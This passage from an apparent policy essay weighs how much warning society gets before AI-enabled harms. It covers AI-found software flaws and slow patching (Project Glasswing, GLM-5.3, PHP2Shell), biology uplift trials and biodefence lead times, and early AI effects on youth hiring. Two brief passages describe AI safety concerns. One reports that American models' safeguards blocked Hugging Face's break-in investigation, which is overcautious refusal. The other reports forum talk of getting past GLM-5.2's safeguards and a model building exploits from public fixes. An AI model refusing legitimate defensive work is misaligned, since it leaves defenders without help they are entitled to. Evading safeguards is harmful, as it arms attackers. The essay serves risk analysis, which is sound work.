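The calculation so far covers only one threat at a time, but defenders may face new threats before they have finished with hacking. Lawfare, which covers national security law, reports that developers have predicted rapid advances in many dangerous capabilities, some of which may be harder to deal with than Mythos Preview.

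Suppose a new threat appears every four months, and one team needs ten months to put protection in place against it. The number of teams must then be at least

10 / 4 = 2.5.

With two teams, the country faces three new threats a year and deals with only 2.4, so the backlog grows by 0.6 a year and reaches three threats after five years. If a new threat came every two months, the country would need five teams to keep up. These numbers are invented, but the backlog grows whenever threats arrive faster than the teams can deal with them.

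The average workload requires two and a half teams, so the country hires three. That is enough if threats arrive exactly four months apart, but real ones would come in clusters. Queueing theory gives a rough estimate of the resulting delays. Assume that threats arrive at random, on average every four months, and that the work varies widely around an average of ten months. With three teams, a new threat waits about 14 months on average before work on it starts. With four teams the wait is about two months, and with five it is about two weeks. A government that hires just enough people to handle the average workload will therefore often be late, and the fourth and fifth teams are worth paying for even though they will sometimes be idle.

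Hiring more teams ends the waiting, but each job still takes ten months. If the buffer is five months, as it roughly was after Mythos Preview, society is exposed to each threat for five months after the buffer ends, even when a team starts on the first day. With a new threat every four months, society is exposed to more than one at a time on average. The overlap does less harm if one measure deals with several threats. For example, a hospital that learns to install updates quickly is also better protected against the next hacking model.

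London's flood planners work on a much longer timescale, allowing thirty years to replace the Thames Barrier and five years between checks. If open-weight models lag the frontier by six months, they could match ten successive frontier models between one check and the next. The planners also mostly face a single threat, which doesn't get cheaper for an enemy to copy.

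## Software security in 2026: a test of adaptation at short notice

In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview, which gave them a chance to repair important software before anyone else built an equivalent model. This is the closest thing so far to a field trial of Toner's adaptation buffer, because the dates of the warning, the end of the notice period and many of the repairs are known.

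### What Project Glasswing found and fixed

Anthropic's programme, Project Glasswing, began on 7 April with about 50 partners, which build or maintain software that much of the internet depends on. They used Mythos Preview to search their own code. By 22 May, they had found more than ten thousand flaws rated high or critical, the two most serious grades, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The internet company Cloudflare alone found 2,000, of which 400 were serious.

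Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, got the most visible benefit. It fixed 423 security bugs in April, compared with roughly 420 in the previous fourteen months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla could move quickly because it writes and repairs Firefox and distributes the updates itself.

Open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse, had a harder time. Volunteers maintain many of them, and one project may be part of thousands of products. Anthropic itself scanned more than 1,000 of these projects and counted how many serious flaws had reached each stage by 22 May.

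| Stage | Serious flaws |
|---|---|
| Suspected by Mythos Preview | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Fixed | 75 |

The 530 include some that maintainers had asked to receive unchecked. Reviewers confirmed 62.4% of the flaws they checked as serious. If the same share holds for all 6,202, about 3,900 are serious, but nobody had yet looked at most of them.

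Fewer than one in seven of the reported flaws had a fix. Anthropic gave three reasons: many reports were only weeks old, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and those doing the repairs were already overloaded. Some had asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly. *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, a post on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, calls the shortage of fixes weird and criticizes Anthropic for expecting people to trust it without seeing the details. It also says Mythos is no better than other models at finding flaws.

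By late August, the reports were too old for their age to explain the shortage of fixes. All 530 had passed the 90 days that researchers customarily allow before they publish a flaw. Yet on 2 November, Anthropic's public ledger listed 37,966 suspected flaws of all grades, with only 217 marked as fixed, according to *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) by the security company VulnCheck. VulnCheck calculated that the ledger had gained nearly 12,000 entries in two months but only 15 fixes.

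VulnCheck is too harsh in calling this a staggering failure, because the larger number includes minor flaws and mistaken findings, and the smaller one is probably an undercount. VulnCheck itself traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic, about twice as many as the ledger marks as fixed. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German reply to VulnCheck, adds that outsiders can measure only the open-source part of the project, because partners such as Microsoft and Cisco repair their own products quietly. Outsiders therefore cannot calculate Glasswing's overall success rate, but in open-source software, findings are accumulating much faster than repairs.

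Some of the findings also waste maintainers' time. In October Anthropic launched a scanning service for open-source projects that leaves more of the checking to maintainers. The maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, rejected 19 of the 34 published reports about it, rated six as low severity and had yet to assess the other nine.

### How much notice defenders had

On 14 August the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which it had trained to find flaws through practice in controlled environments. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, Z.ai planned to hold back the weights for two weeks of safety work while selected security partners used the model. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) records that the weights appeared on 28 August.

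| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since 7 April |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Glasswing begins with about 50 partners | 0 |
| 22 May | Anthropic reports more than 10,000 serious flaws | 45 |
| 13 June | Z.ai releases GLM-5.2 | 67 |
| 14 August | Z.ai announces GLM-5.3 | 129 |
| 28 August | GLM-5.3's weights appear | 143 |
| 21 October | PHP's developers issue emergency fixes | 197 |

The first partners therefore had 143 days before an open-weight model of this kind was available to everyone. Z.ai's delay accounted for 14 of those days, about a tenth.

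Most defenders had less time or weaker tools than the programme's first members. Anthropic later added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare, according to Plushcap's *Expanding Project Glasswing*. Davison (2026) reported the expansion on 5 June in *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach*, so the newcomers had about twelve weeks. A small hospital outside the programme heard the same warning in April but could search its systems only with weaker models, and depended on its suppliers for most repairs anyway.

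The period was also short by the software industry's customs. Someone who discovers a flaw normally waits 90 days before publishing it, or about 45 days after a fix becomes available, so that users have time to update. Any flaw a researcher reported after 30 May was still within its 90 days when GLM-5.3's weights came out.

The count of 143 days assumes that GLM-5.3 roughly matched Mythos Preview, which people dispute. A model that matched it at finding flaws may have arrived sooner. SecureWorld's *Alert* describes the previous model, GLM-5.2, as already in roughly the same range as Mythos on targeted tests of this skill. If so, the notice for that skill was only 67 days.

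Building a working attack is a separate skill from finding a flaw, and the August model, GLM-5.3, improved much more at building attacks. By Z.ai's own figures, the score on CyberGym, which tests finding flaws, rose from 77.2 for GLM-5.2 to 84.5 for GLM-5.3, while the score on ExploitBench, which tests building attacks, rose from 24.4 to 54.4.

Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic treated GLM-5.3 as comparable to Mythos Preview at building complete attacks. The security firm Irregular found it the strongest open model it had tested, but it trailed the leading models and completed only 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks even once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 was also behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It could trail the leaders of August or October and still equal Mythos Preview,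 which was announced in April, but the six-to-seven-month lag that Barry measured counts against a full match. Counting back from GLM-5.3's release in August gives January or February, before that announcement. Only counting back from October gives April, and GLM-5.3 was already about two months old by then. So 28 August is a reasonable date for the arrival of a broadly similar open-weight model, but the notice for the hardest attacks may have been longer than 143 days.

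Criminals with access to the weights still need a machine powerful enough to run the model. KIberblick gives 217 gigabytes as the minimum and calls the hardware requirement brutal. People without such a machine can rent one or pay a company that already runs the model.

### The October disclosures

In October, serious flaws in widely used software came to light so quickly that people began to talk of "Black October". The best known were in PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites. On 21 October its developers issued emergency fixes for two critical flaws, as The Next Web reported in *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). Security researchers had found both in audits that used OpenAI and Google models.

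Word of the flaws, which became known as PHP2Shell, leaked early. Many people feared that attackers with AI would act before website owners could install the fixes. According to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026), the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, were among those that temporarily limited access to their sites. By 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable on purpose, but nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026).

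At most five days passed between the emergency fixes and the first confirmed break-ins. That was far too little time for every site to update, so limiting access mattered. Like the river walls that engineers raised while London waited for the Thames Barrier, it protected people until the lasting measure was ready. But readers lost part of the service, and a hospital could not block access to patients' records so easily.

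The PHP flaws are weak evidence about open-weight models because defenders found the flaws first, using closed models. In one respect, adaptation worked in October as its advocates hoped, since the audits exposed flaws that criminals might otherwise have found. But attackers also learn about a flaw whenever one is published, so users then have to install the fix before attackers exploit it.

### From finding a flaw to installing the fix

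To protect a system from a flaw, people have to find the flaw, write a fix, release it to users and install it on every affected machine. Glasswing made finding flaws much faster, but the other three steps depend more on people, contracts and working hours.

Anthropic found that open-source maintainers took two weeks on average to fix a serious flaw that Mythos Preview had discovered. That average excludes flaws not yet fixed, so the typical delay may be longer. Newer software also has a backlog. In November the security firm Alt Security disclosed dozens of flaws in programs that connect AI assistants to other computer systems. Matthews (2026) reported in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* that developers had released fixes for the five flaws the firm had described publicly, but that many of the others were still unfixed.

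Releasing a security fix has become more dangerous. Open-source developers often publish a fix in their code before it reaches users in an update, and attackers can read that code. Turning a fix into an attack used to take expertise and a lot of time. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested whether GLM-5.3 could now do it alone. For each of the six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, they gave the model only what was public on the release date.

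GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six. Each attack let a web page read files on a visitor's computer and cost about $1,000 in computing. The model had up to 48 hours, and its fastest attempt took 12. No company that supplied the model intervened, although the researchers described the work only as a security exercise.

The $1,000 price leaves out preparation. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox research, partly to build a realistic test environment. A similar effort against Google's Chrome browser cost about $100,000 and failed, though they warn that a stronger model or better instructions might succeed. The most recent Firefox attacks also relied on an unpublished flaw. Mozilla fixed it on 27 October after the researchers reported it, so Firefox should now be harder to attack in this way.

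Both browsers now release updates every week. If Mozilla publishes a fix the day after an update, users wait six days for it. An attacker who needs two days to build an attack can use it for four days, even against people who install every update immediately. Ament and colleagues therefore advise developers to keep fixes private until they are ready to ship them, and to ship them sooner.

Installing patches is usually the slowest step, and the best figures on it come from before 2026. In its *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report*, the telecoms company Verizon found that once a patch was available, organisations needed about 55 days to fix half of the flaws that attackers were known to be using. About 8% were still open after a year. If the number of unfixed flaws had kept halving every 55 days, only 1% would have been left by then, so some systems evidently go unrepaired for much longer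 than the 55-day figure suggests.

Hospitals have many such systems. A scanner may run on old software that only its manufacturer can change, and staff can't switch it off whenever an update arrives. In March 2017 Microsoft released a fix for a flaw in Windows, and 59 days later the WannaCry attack used that flaw to lock computers around the world. It disrupted about a third of the trusts that run hospitals and other health services in England, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation: WannaCry cyber attack and the NHS* (2017). The health service had sent alerts asking trusts to install the fix. The auditors also found that better management of internet-facing firewalls would have protected even the organisations that had not installed it.

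Electricity companies also have reason to install updates slowly, because a bad update could interrupt the supply. CIP-007, a reliability standard for the North American grid, gives a utility 35 days to assess a security update and another 35 to install it or plan another way to reduce the risk. A utility can therefore follow the rule and still be running the old software after ten weeks.

Small organisations often have nobody responsible for installing updates. In the British government's *Cyber Security Breaches Survey 2023*, 31% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within 14 days, down from 43% two years earlier. Many programs update automatically, but most businesses had no such deadline for the ones that don't.

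### Whether AI makes the response fast enough

The main reply to the objection that AI moves too fast is that AI also helps defenders move faster. Mozilla's experience in April is good evidence of this, and so is that of businesses using Claude Security, a tool sold by Anthropic. They fixed more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with Claude Opus 4.7, a model less capable at hacking than Mythos Preview. Planners who assume that organisations respond to this year's AI at 2017 speeds will be too pessimistic about some of them.

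The gain depends on how much of the response AI can speed up. Let F be the time spent on finding and fixing flaws, s the number of times faster AI makes that work, and H the time for everything else. The response time is then

F / s + H.

Suppose an organization needs six months to find and fix flaws in its software, then four more to test, approve and install the fixes. If AI makes the first part ten times faster, that part takes 0.6 months and the whole response falls from ten months to 4.6. Even if AI did the first part instantly, the response would still take four months. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who described it for computers in 1967.

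A 4.6-month response would just fit within the 4.7 months that Glasswing's first partners had, but it would be too slow for the organisations that joined in June, which had about 2.8 months. Making AI another ten times faster at finding and fixing flaws would save only about half a month, while halving the other four months of the response would save two.

Real figures give a similar result. Writing an open-source fix takes two weeks, releasing it takes a week, and it takes 55 days for half of organisations to install it, for a total of 76 days. If AI wrote every fix instantly, 62 days would remain. The figures come from different kinds of software and are not a forecast, but installation would have to become several times faster to stop being the longest step.

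Businesses used Claude Security to fix 2,100 flaws in three weeks, whereas open-source maintainers had fixed 75 of the serious flaws in Anthropic's count by 22 May. Anthropic attributes much of the difference to how repairs are organised. A business can fix its own code at once, while an outsider has to check a flaw, report it to a volunteer and wait. Funding maintainers might therefore protect more software than building a better model would.

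Studies of ordinary programming find the same bottleneck. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had told them to double their output with AI. They submitted twice as many changes, and the share that the firm later had to undo did not rise. Speed did not visibly harm quality there, which is encouraging for people who want AI to write security fixes.

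Getting more software to users is harder. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). Downloads also lagged behind coding activity, but they are a poor guide to security updates because downloads of ordinary software depend on whether anybody wants it. The gap between writing and releasing is more relevant, because a security fix also has to pass review and testing. METR's finding that maintainers would reject about half of AI-written changes that pass an automated test suggests why people are still involved.

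AI could also speed up the later steps. A hospital might use it to check whether an update will break the program that displays X-rays, a worry that often delays installation. Customers don't have to install updates to web services, because the provider updates them for everyone. These improvements would reduce H, the part of the formula that now matters most. But organisations would have to change who may approve an update and how much risk they accept, and many will be cautious after the CrowdStrike failure of 2024.

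AI also makes attackers faster. GLM-5.3 built its Firefox attacks within two days, an interval few attackers could have used without AI. A defender who cuts installation time from 55 days to 20 has made real progress but will still be late if the attack arrives on the second day. Anthropic therefore recommends measures that work whichever flaw comes next, such as a second proof of identity at login, safer default settings and records that reveal an intruder. The auditors' finding about firewalls and WannaCry supports that advice.

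A programmer's essay, jyn.dev's *a year to fix security*, reaches much the same conclusion. It argues that programmers could, for once, find and fix flaws across the whole software industry before attackers catch up, but that deploying the fixes is the hard part. Security experts said the same in Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*, after Anthropic reorganised Glasswing into three levels of access in October.

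### Would an open release in April have been a disaster?

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thinks the danger of Mythos Preview was exaggerated. He argued in the autumn that if the model's weights had leaked in April, the world would have been "more or less fine", with security incidents rising faster than they already were but not jumping suddenly. He cited GLM-5.3, which he thought had reached the same level of ability. More than a month after its release, he saw little public sign that much had changed.

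*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), published on 30 October, revisits the warnings Lambert had been arguing against. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the *80,000 Hours* podcast, had said in April that Mythos in the hands of criminals or hostile states would be "an actual disaster". Anthropic had written that the fallout from the spread of such abilities "could be severe". Mowshowitz had predicted "chaos", because attackers could choose from unknown flaws in nearly all software. Lambert found this last warning more reasonable than the others.

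The warnings differ in how easily events could prove them wrong. A calm autumn would be evidence against Wiblin's warning if GLM-5.3 really is equivalent, but it can't refute Anthropic's statement that severe harm was possible. Mowshowitz's word "chaos" could describe October fairly well for the people who had to repair PHP, even though most of the public noticed little.

There are good reasons why a dangerous ability might do limited damage at first. In Axios' June article *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, a security consultant reported that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get round GLM-5.2's safeguards. But he also said that many AI-made attacks so far had been poor, and that criminals lacked the skill to use the models on a large scale. Lambert says of the Firefox experiment that an attacker with a working flaw would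 still have to get victims to visit the right website. VulnCheck found that attackers had used only two of the 442 published flaws it traced to Anthropic.

Defenders can also use open models, which Lambert regards as a source of balance. For example, Axios reported that when the AI company Hugging Face investigated a break-in involving OpenAI's models, safeguards kept American models from helping, so the company used the open model GLM-5.2.

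The main weakness in Lambert's argument is the comparison between April and August. GLM-5.3 arrived after defenders had spent 143 days looking for flaws with Mythos Preview. An open release in April would have given attackers the same model on the first day, before Mozilla fixed hundreds of Firefox bugs that month. September may have been fairly quiet because the 143-day buffer helped, so it doesn't show that April would have been quiet.

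Still, the repairs can't fully explain why no catastrophe had followed by November, when maintainers had fixed only a small part of the flaws Anthropic had found in open-source software. If unrepaired flaws led quickly to disaster, there should have been more signs of it by then. Lambert is probably right that attackers' skills, motives and patience limit the damage at least as much as their access to a model does.

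How long that will last is less certain. Two months is a short trial, and victims of a careful intruder may take much longer than that to discover the breach. Lambert wrote that he largely stood by his view but was nervous about it, and that he was no expert in security. He was writing just after reports that hackers had stolen billions from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, though he thought an industry with a long history of thefts was a poor indicator. He also noted reports that emergency responders were under strain, which he took as a sign that the system was working. In late November Matthews referred to further outages and cyberattacks in the United States and elsewhere, but these are evidence against Lambert's view only if open-weight models made them possible.

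By the end of October, Lambert doubted that "fine" was the right word. He now expected the software industry to have to make an expensive change in how it works, and he gave more credit to people in AI safety who had predicted a period of instability. This is a substantial concession, but most of his original claim still holds, because he had always expected more incidents.

Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* defends a similar position. It accepts that criminals with open models may do billions of dollars of damage, but argues that society can see this happening and respond, so it need not act on the worst forecasts in advance. Road safety improved this way, as people learned from successive crashes. The argument is strong for thefts that insurers can repay, but weaker for attacks on hospitals, because some patients can't wait for care while their hospital learns from the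 attack. WannaCry forced the English health service to cancel an estimated 19,000 appointments.

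## Slower harms: biological attack, job loss and unequal capacity to adapt

A hacker can use a new model the day it is released, because the model and its target are both software. Most other harms take longer. A would-be bioterrorist needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as the information a model can provide. An employer who hopes to replace staff with AI has to reorganise the work first, and in fields such as medicine may need a regulator's permission. These delays give people more time to adapt even if nobody slows the spread of AI. But the protective measures also take longer, and some people are much better able than others to use the extra time.

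### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The best evidence on practical skill comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial in a Massachusetts laboratory. The researchers randomly divided 153 people with hardly any laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, into two groups. Both groups could use the ordinary internet, and one could also use the best models then available from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone for four hours a day on five tasks that resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They used a harmless virus, and nobody taught them the techniques.

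Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). That difference could easily be due to chance. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, but participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. People with AI lost confidence in it over the eight weeks, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

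Too few people succeeded for the trial to rule out that AI helps novices. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, a trial of this size would detect a doubling of the odds only about 36% of the time. When they pooled all five tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes a slight hindrance and a substantial benefit, but a tenfold boost is very unlikely for those models and users.

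Before the results came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The forecast was that 12% of novices would succeed without AI and 27% with it. Forecasters overestimated both the novices and the models here, whereas they underestimated AI in mathematics and hacking.

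A real attacker would face obstacles that the trial left out, such as obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and joining the separate steps into one project. But the participants had only eight weeks, could not study at home and could not ask another person for help, restrictions that an attacker would not face.

The bigger uncertainty is about later models. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the trial team's own summary, calls the result a snapshot of AI in mid-2025. For *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026), Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reviewed the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. They found that the models had often given wrong advice on a planning step that people can do entirely on a computer. The trial had counted 56 people with AI as getting past this step, and 12 of them (21%) completed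 the task. The review found that only 29 had a plan that could have worked, so the success rate for the practical part could be as high as 12 in 29 (41%).

Some of the people with bad plans might have failed in the lab anyway, so 41% is the top of the range. Still, lack of practical skill stopped fewer people than the trial first suggested. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better, so a repeat of the trial today could well find a larger effect.

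Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate on purely computer-based biology tasks as novices with only the internet. The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert score for comparison. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not using the models to their full capability.

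Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, go further and argue that lack of laboratory experience is a weak safeguard, because the simplest forms of misuse need only basic skills. More than nine in ten of the trial's participants failed, so inexperience was clearly a barrier for them. But a barrier that stops nineteen people in twenty protects much better against one attacker than against hundreds. The barrier may also weaken. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* raises the possibility that machines will eventually do the laboratory work, in which case a user's lack of laboratory skill would no longer matter.

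### How long biological defences take to build

In February 2025, OpenAI warned that its models might soon help novices create known biological threats. Some defences have to be complete before an attack. For others, part of the work can begin only once doctors have found the disease.

| Defence | When people have to complete it | How long it has taken |
|---|---|---|
| Screening of DNA orders | Before an attack | 17 years from the first US guidance to full enforcement |
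| Stocks of respirators | Before an outbreak | Months to raise production in an emergency |
| Disease monitoring | Before an outbreak | About two years to reach a thousand US sites |
| Vaccine against a new disease | As soon as possible after detection | 326 days for covid-19 |

Many laboratories order synthetic DNA from specialist companies, which can screen the sequence and the customer before shipping. Screening works regardless of which AI model the customer has used, if any. The US government first published voluntary guidance on screening in 2010, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). It finalised a revision in 2023, and an executive order then made screening a condition of federal funding. Another order cancelled that requirement in 2025.

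NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* reports that the replacement appeared on 5 November 2026, 15 months after its deadline, and takes full effect in October 2027. October 2027 is 32 months after OpenAI's warning. If open-weight models can give novices dangerous help within a year of frontier models doing so, they will be available well before the rule takes full effect. Screening would be in time only if the need for materials, equipment and practical skill delayed attackers for the remaining 20 months or more. Hardly any of the policy's delay was technical, because companies were already screening orders in 2010.

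The new policy is much stronger than the old one. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences must buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers, and a government standards body will test the screening software. Researchers who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy also covers machines that make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory. But the rules do not apply to privately funded laboratories, and suppliers that serve only private customers have little reason to pay for screening. NTI, a security non-profit, wants Congress to close this gap by combining two pending bills.

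*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) describes efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand to develop their own rules, and suggests that foreign suppliers may adopt American standards to keep their American customers. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad and colleagues, 2026) sets a goal for 2030 that more than 80% of suppliers screen both orders and customers, and that 90% recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Even if the industry meets that goal, it will do so almost five years after the warning.

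Respirators, close-fitting masks that filter the air, would help against almost any disease that spreads through the air. *Reusable respirators are needed in the Strategic National Stockpile* (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, 2025) reports that most respirators in the US national stockpile in January 2025 were disposable and foreign-made, and that increasing the supply in an emergency can take months. Reusable respirators last far longer, so a small stock could protect essential workers throughout an outbreak.

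The Federation of American Scientists' *Protecting U.S. Critical Infrastructure with Resilience Caches of Reusable Respirators* extrapolates from history to put the chance of another pandemic in the next 20 years at 4% to 11% or more. Suppose a city can spend $10 million on a stock of respirators that lasts 20 years and would save it $200 million in a pandemic. The stock is worth buying if the chance of a pandemic in that time is above 5%. Natural diseases alone may well put the chance above that, and the added risk from AI strengthens the case for buying.

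In the United States, responsibility for such stocks is shifting towards states and localities. ASPR, the agency that runs the national stockpile, says in a post, *Preparedness Starts with Ready Jurisdictions* (2026), that the stockpile now gives priority to specialised medicines that nobody else holds. ASPR expects states and localities to store ordinary protective equipment themselves, according to its *Jurisdictional Stockpile Program*. A growing number do, but others are still working out how, so a nurse's protection may depend on which state she works in.

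How early everyone else can start responding to an outbreak depends on disease monitoring. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention began its national wastewater testing programme in September 2020 and had more than a thousand sites by the end of 2022. Most of these sites look for particular known germs, so they might miss an engineered one. Laboratories can instead sequence all the genetic material in a sample, but this costs more, and in 2025 far fewer places were doing it.

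For covid-19, 326 days passed between the publication of the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020 and Britain's approval of the first thoroughly tested vaccine. Scientists had already spent years working on related viruses, so a vaccine for a less familiar disease could take longer. CEPI, an international fund for vaccine research, hopes to cut the time to 100 days. But in August 2025 the US health department began winding down 22 projects, worth nearly $500 million, on mRNA vaccines, the type that Britain approved first. Coordination also takes time. ASPR's *The PHEMCE Ensures Effective Medical Countermeasure Coordination* (2026) lists separate agencies for basic research, advanced development and approval, none of which can deliver a vaccine alone.

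The defences work best together because an outbreak grows by doubling. If N people have a disease when doctors detect it, and the number doubles every d days, then after t days it reaches

N × 2^(t/d).

Suppose doctors detect an outbreak at 1,000 cases, cases double every ten days, and a vaccine arrives 100 days after detection. By then there are about a million cases. Detecting the outbreak 30 days earlier, at 125 cases, reduces this to 128,000. If respirators and other precautions instead slow the doubling to every 20 days, the figure is 32,000. With both, it is 4,000. Real outbreaks slow down as people become immune or stay at home, so these numbers are only illustrative. But if the vaccine took 326 days, an unchecked outbreak would infect everybody it could long before the vaccine arrived. A country without respirators or early detection therefore can't count on a vaccine arriving in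 time.

### The argument that economic effects take decades

Biological defences have extra time because laboratory work is hard, and the economy has extra time because organisations change slowly. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the economic argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did.

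"AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes inventing AI methods from developing applications and from adopting them. A laboratory may produce a better model in months. Turning it into a product that a hospital can trust takes longer, because mistakes can harm patients and some appear only in real use. One tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, looked accurate in testing but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Its developers had trained it on data that included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly relying on the doctor's diagnosis.

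Adoption takes longest, because people have to change how they work. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor saved little. The large gains came when they laid out whole factories around the production line, which also meant hiring and training people differently. Nearly forty years passed between Edison's first power station and a clear effect on productivity. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for no more than 3.5% of working hours. That share has surely risen since, but it shows that a count of users can greatly overstate adoption.

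Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this would hold however fast the methods improved. Evidence from programming supports them so far, since AI has increased the amount of code people write much more than the amount of software they release. But their argument is mainly about how long the benefits take to arrive. An employer may need years to rebuild a department around AI but can quickly cancel next year's graduate intake. Some of the harm to workers could therefore come before the productivity gains.

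### Young workers and the missing hires

Payroll records suggest that this may already be happening. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, followed millions of American workers through June 2026 and found no widespread loss of jobs. But among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by about 11% since November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared. In less exposed occupations it had grown by about 10%. Dividing one by the other gives

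0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81,

so young people in exposed occupations were about 19% below where they would be if they had kept pace. A year earlier the gap was 15%. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

AI would explain some features of the pattern. The summary *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026) reports that the declines are concentrated where people use AI to automate tasks, while employment is flat or rising where people use it to assist them. Young workers have lost ground in jobs that depend on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, while older workers have gained in jobs that depend on experience.

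Researchers still disagree about whether AI is the cause. Iscenko and Millet (2026) examined an earlier version of the study and called the diagnosis flawed. The main rival explanation is that higher interest rates led companies to hire less. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap kept widening well after rates peaked, and that it remains when they leave out technology firms. They also concede that the gap shrinks when they account for education, that part of the trend began before people used generative AI widely, and that their payroll sample shows larger gaps than national surveys do.

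Studies elsewhere are mixed. SIEPR, a policy institute at Stanford, notes that other researchers have found similar effects on young people's hiring in the United States and Britain. The Banque de France reported in October 2026 that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, with no visible fall in total employment. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring. Youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs that have little to do with AI, which suggests that AI isn't the only reason young people there struggle to find work.

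The largest estimate comes from the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs in the United States than the pre-pandemic trend would predict, Axios reported in November 2026. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. They attribute the shortfall to companies not hiring people, and consider AI a possible cause. The 1.5 million figure is only right if the pre-pandemic trend would have continued, which is doubtful after so much hiring in 2021 and 2022.

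The evidence fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view of the economy as a whole, where 1.5 million jobs would be about 1% of the total, but it fits less well for people starting their careers. If AI explains even half of the gap among young workers, some of them felt a serious effect within four years.

A drop in hiring also comes with little warning. American law requires large employers to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff, but no employer has to announce a decision not to fill a job. Brynjolfsson and colleagues first documented the pattern in August 2025, almost three years after ChatGPT appeared. They now plan to update their figures every month, which should shorten the delay next time.

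### What happened to coal regions

The Resources essay proposed retraining and wage insurance for people who lose work to AI. Governments have already tried to help workers in coal regions as the industry declined, and some had decades of notice.

British pits closed quickly in the 1980s and early 1990s. Beatty and Fothergill (1996), in *Labour market adjustment in areas of chronic industrial decline*, found that the main result was men leaving the labour market, often on sickness benefits, rather than high recorded unemployment. *Twenty years on* (Beatty, Fothergill and Powell, 2007) estimated that by 2004 new jobs for men had replaced only about 60% of those lost. In Appalachia, according to *The Economic Impact of the Coal Boom and Bust* (Black, McKinnish and Sanders, 2005), every ten coal jobs lost led to the loss of about three and a half other local jobs.

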